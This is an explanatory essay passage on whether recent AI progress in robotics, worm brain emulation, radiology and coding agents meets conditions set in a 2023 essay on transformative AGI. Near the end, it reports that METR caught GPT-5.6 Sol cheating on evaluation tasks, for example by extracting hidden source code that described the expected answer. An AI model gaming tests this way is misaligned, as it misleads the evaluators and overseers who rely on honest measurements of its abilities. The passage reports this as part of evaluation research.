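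Simulation still helps develop such robots. The British company Humanoid did much of the work on its factory robot in a virtual environment, which reportedly cut development from as much as two years to about seven months. Writing the physics by hand is difficult, so some researchers hope to use world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learn from video to predict what will happen. But the most common approach to general-purpose handling has been to train robots on demonstrations.

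### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and puts out movements for a robot's arms and hands. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so that it can recognise a dish and a sink. They then train it on recordings of the work. In the simplest version, the loss is

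−log p(a | o, ℓ)

where a is the movement the demonstrator made, o is what the cameras saw and ℓ is the instruction. This is the loss of a language model with movements in place of the next piece of text.

The method is attractive because it needs no simulator and no score for each task. Its weakness is that the robot mostly sees examples of people doing things properly. If it knocks a cup slightly out of place, it may face a situation that few demonstrations cover, which makes its next movement more likely to be wrong. Long jobs make this worse. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 20-step job only about two-thirds of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and recover.

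Some of the recordings come from an operator controlling the robot remotely. The robot can certainly make the movements recorded this way, but every hour of data occupies both a robot and a person. Other recordings come from people doing the work themselves while wearing cameras or gloves, or using hand-held grippers, that record their movements. This is cheaper, but the developers have to translate human movements into ones that the robot can make. Ordinary video of people at work is more plentiful than either, but it doesn't record how hard a hand pressed and often shows only part of what the fingers did.

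Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had suggested something similar in 2023 as a possible way to train machines faster than people learn. Developers might record people at work with cameras in many places, or even attach sensors to the workers, and pre-train a model on the data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that anyone could collect such data for enough tasks in time.

In the walking run described above, the simulator produced 34 days of experience in minutes on a single chip. An operator working 40 hours a week would need about 20 weeks to record that much. Developers only have to do this recording once if the demonstrations teach skills that carry over to many jobs.

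Remote control also partly answers Sanders's doubts about robot bodies. If an operator can make a robot load a dishwasher and the trained model can't, the arms and fingers aren't the cause of the failure. The recordings show that the bodies are at least adequate for the tasks people demonstrate, but not whether the robots are fast or cheap enough to employ.

### Unfamiliar homes and objects

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested its model in three homes that were not in the training data. It reported in *π0.5* (2025) that two types of robot "consistently" succeeded in tidying the kitchens and bedrooms, putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in the sink. The company also ran more controlled tests in mock rooms.

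Even a robot with a perfect record in three homes might fail in most others. If it could cope with only 37% of homes, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing in three picked at random. Physical Intelligence also ran the test itself and chose tasks in which a mistake does little harm. The result is still relevant to the four conditions, because nobody had collected a dataset in those homes or built a simulation of them.

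*GAE* (2025) is less positive about models of this type. It argues that conventional vision-language-action models tend to memorise particular movements because their training data is too uniform, and that they do much worse when the camera moves or the scene or object is new. The researchers have a competing method to promote, and their own tests of transfer to new environments were in simulation. But their criticism is compatible with Physical Intelligence's claim that its model generalised much further than earlier ones.

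More varied data may have made the difference. If so, the useful measurement is how success on unfamiliar objects changes as developers add hours of demonstrations. A steady improvement, like the fall in prediction error that Waymo's researchers found for driving, would suggest current methods can go further. If success kept rising on familiar objects but levelled off on unfamiliar ones, more of the same data would not be enough. A robot in a new home also has to finish the job to count as successful, because a small error in predicting its next movement can still break a plate.

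### Humanoids at work in factories

Robots have longer published records in factories than in homes, though mainly for simple jobs. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid Figure 02 worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It performed the same operation throughout, in an area people had prepared for it, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Such a robot can slow down or stop if a part is different or in an unexpected position.

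Siemens tested a robot from Humanoid at a factory in Germany. According to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026), the robot moved about 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours and completed over 90% of its tasks. That is good for a trial, but a worker who failed at nearly one task in ten would need someone nearby to fix the mistakes.

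The most informative case is ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese wheel-bearing manufacturer that uses about 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics to load parts and move materials. The robots can handle more than ten types of part. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98% after around 1,000 hours of operation and more than 60,000 parts. That is about 60 parts an hour, so a 2% failure rate would mean just over one failure an hour.

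The robots take 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker completes in about 15. A robot at this speed would have to cost about $10 an hour, including repairs and supervision, to match a worker who costs $25 an hour, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. If the 1,000 hours of running time is the total for all the robots, together they worked about half as long in a year as one full-time employee.

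These figures come from the companies that make or use the robots, and nobody independent seems to have checked them against human workers on the same line. They also describe jobs the companies picked because robots could do them. City News Service reported that humanoids are not expected to take over wiring, welding or painting in car production for at least eight years.

The robots at ZhaoFeng could not hold parts steadily at first, so engineers put them through about 15,000 rounds of grasp training, adjusting the grip force and software as they went. The robots could succeed more than 95% of the time in the laboratory, but the engineers had to keep adding data from the production line to handle oil on the floor, passing workers and changes in the light. A new human employee would also have to learn the job, but would need far fewer than 15,000 practice grasps.

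### Walking, handling and the four conditions

Walking does not meet the condition on simulators, because the standard method depends on an accurate one. But a simulator may be more a convenience than a necessity, since developers use one mostly because simulated falls don't damage the robot. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) reports training a small four-legged robot to walk on the real machine in "only a modest number of trials".

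Walking seems to meet the condition on task-specific data easily, but only because the simulator generates the giant dataset that developers would otherwise have to record. The condition on engineering now looks much easier to meet than it did in 2023. Physics simulators took decades to develop, but they serve many tasks, and teams starting now can reuse most of the software. Rudin and colleagues used their method for several different robots in simulation, including one with an arm on its back. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, needed thirty years to reach its 2023 standard with hand-written control.

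Walking robots cope with a shove or a slippery floor because their training includes thousands of versions of both. They are less dependable in conditions outside the range that engineers varied in training, and the half-marathon rules allowed for plenty of falls. A walking robot can recover from many surprises by quickly moving a foot to where it will stop the fall, but a robot that finds a broken glass in the sink has no similar all-purpose reaction.

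Handling objects is almost the opposite case. Vision-language-action models can work without an accurate simulator, which is a real step towards general learning as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe it. It is less clear how much task-specific data they need. Physical Intelligence's robots needed no data from the homes where they were tested, while ZhaoFeng's needed thousands of practice grasps for a few types of part. The jobs required different levels of reliability, since a tidying robot can drop a sock and try again, but a robot on a production line must get the same result hundreds of times a day.

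Setting up a factory robot now takes months of engineering instead of decades. That engineering still has to be repeated for new sites and parts, and transformative AGI would have to learn nearly all physical jobs affordably. Robots still fail most clearly on edge cases. In the published trials, they have mostly not had to handle edge cases themselves, because the trials used a prepared work area, a short list of parts, or people nearby who could step in.

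Developers got robots to walk with neural networks, an algorithm from 2017 and much faster simulation, so walking is no longer a good example of a task that needs a new kind of learning. Handling objects is still a fair example for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to use, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether the problem is a missing algorithm or too little varied data. The driving companies had fleets that could record thousands of hours in ordinary use, while similar fleets of robots that handle objects are only beginning to appear.

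### The simulated worm

The worm in the essay is *C. elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped its connectome, the diagram of which neurons connect to which. The leaders of OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate the animal, expected to succeed by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that simulated worms still could not crawl or eat, and they blamed missing algorithms.

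They were wrong about crawling, at least in a limited sense. *Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018) had described a simulated worm whose nervous system could make it crawl forwards, crawl backwards and turn if exactly the right combinations of neurons were stimulated. BAAIWorm, a more detailed model of the worm's brain, body and surroundings, followed in December 2024 (National Biomedical Imaging Center, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*). But nobody has faithfully simulated the whole animal.

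The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron acts on another, so *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) estimates these strengths by fitting them to recordings of the worm's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that recordings alone often can't determine the strengths. Suppose that neuron C responds to A and B with strengths w₁ and w₂. If A and B are always active together, no analysis of the recordings can determine more than the sum w₁ + w₂. To find each strength, an experimenter has to activate one neuron without the other.

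*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lifelike result can prove little. The researchers connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fruit fly's body, and used reinforcement learning to train a network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the network they trained.

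The same caution applies to recent claims about flies, whose far larger wiring diagrams are now available. The start-up Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, but it had not released that connection when The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That September, people posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demos he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One game-playing fly, for example, had overlearned a single track.

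Existing algorithms can thus make a simulated animal move convincingly, and modellers mainly lack measurements of the real animal. A better method of inferring a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry would help, and Zanichelli and colleagues count this as an unsolved problem. But that method would be a tool for neuroscientists, and a machine could learn a nurse's or a plumber's job without it.

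## Radiology and rare conditions

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans (cross-sections of the body computed from X-rays) and MRI scans (which use magnetic fields). In theory, their work suits neural networks better than driving or housework does. A program that reads scans doesn't have to steer or pick up anything, and hospitals already have huge archives of images with doctors' reports.

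Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans recalls that nobody else on stage objected.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that very little of this had happened by 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved about 200 algorithms, and radiologists regularly used AI tools, but as an aid to their own work. Job advertisements for radiologists were rising. The Radiological Society of North America had reported a worldwide shortage in 2022, because training had not kept pace with an ageing population, and following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse.

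Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis and should have made that clear. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he said he was off by about a factor of three. Tripling his five-year forecast would move it to 2031, and tripling his ten-year one would move it to 2046, after the 2043 deadline.

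### Why a classifier can fail in another hospital

Most radiology tools do a single job, such as detecting bleeding in the brain. Such a tool is usually built around a classifier, a network that takes in a scan and outputs the probability that it shows the condition. The tool raises an alert when the probability is above a cut-off. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom it raises an alert, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it doesn't.

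During training, a network can learn to use any clue that helps predict the answer. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network could score well there by detecting the machine instead of the disease, then fail in a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Different scanner settings or a different mix of patients can also make a network fail at a new hospital.

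*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) describes an audit by researchers in Hyderabad that found signs of a related problem. The researchers made heat maps of where four chest X-ray models concentrated their attention, and compared these with the areas that radiologists had marked as diseased. On typical cases, the heat maps were no more accurate than a template of where the disease usually occurs. On unusual cases, two of the models did locate the disease in the particular image, so those two weren't relying only on averages.

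Test scores can also be too high when information leaks from the training data into the test. If developers divide scans at random and one patient has five, some of the five will probably end up in training and others in the test. The network can then score well by recognising the patient's anatomy.

General models may have seen the questions in a public test during pre-training. Mercor, a data company, tested models on a public set of medical questions with images and on 200 unpublished questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 79.5% on the public set to 64.7% on the unpublished questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 83.5% to 62.7%. The unpublished questions may be harder, but scores would also fall if the models had already seen the public ones.

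Rare conditions pose a more basic difficulty because there are few examples to learn from. If a condition appears in one scan in 10,000, a set of 200,000 scans will contain only about 20 examples. Suppose a classifier still catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the other scans. In a million scans, it will find 90 of the 100 real cases but raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be right. A hundred such classifiers for different rare conditions would together raise about one false alarm per scan.

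Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology. By his account, a radiologist needs to see only one example of an obscure condition to recognise it again, and nobody knew how to build a model that could do this. Fischer's claim concerns a missing algorithm, whereas training data from more hospitals might be enough to solve the problem with portable machines.

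### A randomised trial in breast screening

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result of the MASAI trial, which tested whether AI could safely reduce this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading.

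In the AI group, a commercial program highlighted suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, so it passed narrowly. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance.

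Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding additional cancers. Some of these may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have caught.

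The program reduced mammogram readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44% reduction leaves 112. The method can't eliminate more than half of the readings, because a human still reads every mammogram at least once. The MASAI trial is good evidence that software can take over most second readings, but it didn't test whether software could replace the first.

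### Hard cases and overconfident answers

Screening is repetitive, and most of the women screened don't have cancer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), tested general AI models on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases. Each had a single correct diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists averaged 83% accuracy, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

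About three months after the GPT-5 test, the same group tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports a score of 51% through the web interface and an average of 57% over three runs with more reasoning. The web score is within the trainees' 95% interval of 39% to 52%, so the claim that the model surpassed them is shaky. Its improvement over GPT-5 is much larger than its lead over the trainees, and leakage is an unlikely explanation because the researchers had kept the cases private.

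The group's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also measures whether readers know when they are likely to be wrong. They state their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer earns points according to confidence, and a wrong one loses as many. If a reader stakes s points on an answer that is right with probability p, the expected score is

p · s − (1 − p) · s = s · (2p − 1)

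so a reader who is less than 50% sure does better to admit not knowing, which scores zero.

Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3.0 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The models scored lower mainly because they made confident mistakes, and several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

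Larger models may not fix this. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) presents a test of 200 radiology questions. A radiologist labelled the dangerous answers in advance, so a model's safety could be scored separately from its accuracy. Yesil (2026), in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, writes that larger models and more computation raise average accuracy but also raise the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. If that finding holds up, it supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument, which is based on the unreliability of chatbots.

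Perception is another weakness. *ABRA* (2026) sets AI agents 655 tasks at a radiology workstation, with chest CT and breast MRI scans. In one version of a task, a simulated detector supplies the findings, and in the other the agent has to examine the image itself. The performance gap between the two versions suggests that agents struggle mainly with seeing what is in the scan, rather than with planning or operating the software.

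### From single findings to whole scans

To automate all image reading with classifiers, a hospital would need a separate one for every finding, each with its own labelled examples. Peng (2025) notes in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that few diverse, high-quality imaging datasets exist and that fewer still contain expert labels. Vision-language models can get around this by learning from the reports that radiologists have already written. One model can then describe a whole scan, including findings that have no dataset of their own.

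Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a model of this kind for X-rays. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports that it was trained on about 6 million diagnostic studies. The company tested it on a mock version of the exam that British radiologists take. Its median score was 86.5, against an average pass mark of 73.2, while general models failed the exam.

Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed only 24.3% of the papers on the older form of the exam. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this form required correct answers for at least 27 of 30 X-rays. If mistakes were independent, a reader who got 83% of X-rays right would pass about that often. So the low pass rate is compatible with a model that reads X-rays fairly well but makes about five mistakes in every 30.

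Passing an exam may also mean less for a model than for a person. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave models the Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best model got 94.8% of the questions right, but the models did markedly worse on questions with images. The correlation between how hard a question was for people and how hard it was for models was only 0.40.

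Harrison.ai concludes that radiology needs purpose-built training. In RadLE 2.0, however, specialised medical models did worse than the best general ones. Harrison.ai used only X-rays, while the RadLE cases are deliberately difficult. Specialised data may help most with common kinds of scan, and broad pre-training may help most with unusual ones.

In *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports testing whole-scan models on a larger collection of 237,905 scans that radiologists had already read without AI. Across 50 conditions, the models identified an average of about 40% additional findings, which panels of radiologists confirmed without knowing their source. The panels reviewed a sample of cases in which the model, the original radiologist or both had flagged something, so the study can't measure what both missed.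 The research is also the company's own and is unfinished.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to a Royal College of Radiologists figure cited in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. To close that gap without hiring, each radiologist would have to do about 47% more work. Mosaic says radiologists using its models became about 27% more efficient with CT and 31% with X-rays. Even if those gains applied to everything a radiologist does, Britain would still be more than 10% short.

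Part of the reason is that radiologists do more than read images. They discuss findings with other doctors, and some use scans to guide operations, such as blocking a blood vessel. These duties can keep radiologists employed even if software reads every scan perfectly. Transformative AGI would have to do this other work too, but these duties don't show whether reading scans needs a new algorithm.

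Regulation also slows adoption. Fischer doubted that he could get a fully automatic radiologist adopted in the United States even if he had the algorithm. In March 2026, the FDA gave Mosaic's chest X-ray model a designation meant to speed up its review. But Mosaic's models are still investigational, and radiologists check and sign the reports the models help draft.

Liability and payment can have the same effect. If software reads a scan alone and misses a tumour, the hospital and developer may blame each other, whereas a radiologist's signature makes it clearer who is responsible. If an insurer pays only for a doctor's interpretation, a hospital that removes the doctor loses the fee.

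If the law and insurers allowed it, a hospital with radiologist vacancies would have good reason to let software read scans alone. RadLE 2.0 suggests that this would still be a mistake for difficult cases, because the models would make too many confident misdiagnoses. It might already be safe for low-risk mammograms, but finding out would require a trial in which no radiologist reads them.

### How much special data and engineering radiology needs

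Radiology doesn't need a simulator, since models can learn from stored scans. How much specialised data they need depends on the approach. Developers trained and tested the program used in MASAI on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post, and Harrison.ai used 6 million studies. The RadLE results of Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general model, suggest that broad pre-training can replace much of this specialised data, though its training data probably included medical images.

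Engineering effort differs in the same way. Harrison.ai says it has worked on detecting findings for eight years. The best score on the first RadLE test rose from 30% to 51% in about three months, apparently as a by-product of improving a general model. Such fast progress would be surprising if reading unusual scans required an algorithm nobody had invented.

Models still do worst on rare conditions, and part of the problem now is that they don't recognise when a case is beyond their ability. Training may explain this, because tests that reward only correct answers encourage models to guess. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the rate of false statements in its Muse Spark 1.1 model, which more often declines to answer. The same model was the best in RadLE 2.0 at judging when to hand a case to a radiologist. If changes like these are enough, radiology needs better training rather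 than a new kind of learning. But if a model hands over every rare case, a person still has to diagnose them.

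## Language models doing computer work

OpenAI released GPT-4 three months before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their essay. They found the model impressive but too unreliable to be the general learning method they thought was missing.

Unreliability matters most in long jobs, where small errors add up as they do for robots. If a single mistake ruins the result, raising a model's success rate at each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its success rate on a 100-step job from about 37% to 90%. The non-profit research group METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The question is whether developers could fix this with the methods they had.

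### Training on answers that a computer can check

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It may try one approach, detect a mistake and start again. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method with its model R1.

A training step begins with a problem whose answer the developer already knows, such as a competition problem in mathematics with the answer 204. The model writes several solutions, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ. A short program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

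A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the text of the right attempts slightly more likely and the text of the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these scores. The developer repeats the step with a great many problems.

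The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If checking a result with a second method leads to more right answers, the model will learn to do it more often, because attempts that include the check tend to score higher. But the program scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. The method therefore works only on tasks the model can already do occasionally, and it depends on pre-training to make those first successes common enough.

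### Agents and the supposed blockers

An agent is a model that can use tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the model's text, and the model chooses the next step based on that output. A coding agent can read a project's files, change one of them, run the tests and read any error messages, which help it catch mistakes before they ruin the job. Developers can train an agent like a reasoning model, except that one attempt may contain hundreds of commands and the reward may come from automatic tests of the finished program.

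In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and expected it to take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says that tens of thousands of programmers changed their minds at about the same time, mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. Brockman has a product to sell, but Karpathy had publicly doubted agents and had less reason to exaggerate.

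According to Wiblin, prominent people in the industry thought in the autumn of 2025 that agents could not do significant jobs until they became a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning after training, or received some other major architectural improvement. Agents then became useful even though, as far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed blockers. He attributes this to companies putting more data and computation into their best models, including through reinforcement learning. The chance of failing at any one step eventually fell so low that giving an agent a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

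Wiblin can't see inside the laboratories, so he can't rule out that one of them has kept an invention secret. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's view that a big research breakthrough might have started this acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

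### How large the change was

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that scaling is enough, instead suggests in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent improvement in agents came from code interpreters, verification and the software around the model. He sees this as support for his view that neural networks have to be combined with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules.

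Tools clearly matter, but GPT-4 tended to get lost in long jobs even when programmers connected it to similar tools in 2023. The better results came after developers trained models to reason and to use the tools. Marcus may be right that a network without tools would have done much worse, but the network, not the test program, determines which line of code to change.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that systems of specialised agents can learn far more efficiently than one large model. In their derivation, a single model's error falls with the amount of data N as N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. Halving the error then takes about a million times as much data (2²⁰) for a problem with 20 dimensions, and 32 times as much (2⁵) for a specialist handling a five-dimensional part of it. But they assume that the system sends each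 problem to the right specialist with almost no errors, and in messy jobs, identifying the kind of problem is often the hardest part.

Reasoning models could count as just a better training recipe. They are still transformers trained by gradient descent, and DeepSeek's algorithm is closely related to a 2017 algorithm that developers use to teach robots to walk. The new parts are mainly the choice of problems, the source of the reward and the amount of computation.

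Reasoning models could also count as an advance on the order of the transformer because of what they achieved. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), and says it rose two to three times faster after reasoning models arrived than before. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. If more pre-training could not have produced the same gain at a realistic cost, reasoning models were a mid-sized breakthrough. They are the best candidate for one since the 2023 essay.

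Reasoning models suggest that the 60% estimate may be too low, whether or not they count as a breakthrough. If they do, one of the advances that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI would need came about fifteen months after they wrote. If they were only a better recipe, developers turned an unreliable chatbot into a useful programmer without a new algorithm. The estimate could still be right if the remaining work needs something harder to invent.

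### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR publishes the best-known measurements of agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it starts by timing people on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then has each agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

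p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". It measures the difficulty of the tasks. Agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from that update. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those in the last row are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

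| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
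| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months. The rate depends on the tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with the new set and 165 days with the old one. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

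METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, so when an agent can do most of the hardest tasks, few remain to test the limit of its ability. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the others.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) observed that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days. At that rate, GPT-5's 214 minutes would have grown to about seven and a half hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which easily includes that figure. The chart shows that agents improved quickly, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether they improved faster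 than Redwood Research expected.

Measurement got harder in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

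For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks chosen to show how far it might speed up AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Half the time and most of the time

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer who can check its work, but few employers would leave it unsupervised. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. These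 last two figures only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

If Opus 4.5 had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about 32% of its 50% horizon. Its actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which suggests that some tasks are far harder for the agent than their length implies.

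METR found this pattern in GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts can help with the mixed third, but not with the tasks at which the agent always fails. The extra attempts may be affordable. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research in which agents cost about 3% as much as people for the METR tasks they completed. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in a test of improving an AI training program, agents were cheaper than people only on small budgets.

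Marcus argues that reliability is the central problem of generative AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. He points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that software engineers may oversee projects for months or years. He also objects to treating a 16-hour horizon in software as a measure of general ability. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. Most people can do this in two hours, but METR doesn't test it.

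Marcus argued earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that human working time is a strange measure of difficulty. One of METR's tasks, a payment system with awkward rules about currencies and time zones, took experts nearly 24 hours. Much of that time may have gone on reading, typing and keeping track of details, which computers do quickly. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work, so an agent can't get a 1,000-hour score by solving 1,000 one-hour problems. But a long task doesn't necessarily need deep thought.

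Wiblin thinks the horizons are impressive but gives four reasons for caution:

- The tasks are clearly specified work in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, probably the area where AI is strongest. A computer can check the results, so developers can train on this work directly.
- Coding is only one part of AI research, and staff spend less of their time on it as agents take it over. The other parts may lag by years.
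- The people METR timed were new to the code. A regular employee might do some tasks in a tenth of the time, which would make the agents look much less capable.
- A company that wanted to replace its whole staff would need far more than 50% reliability, and so several more doublings of the horizon.

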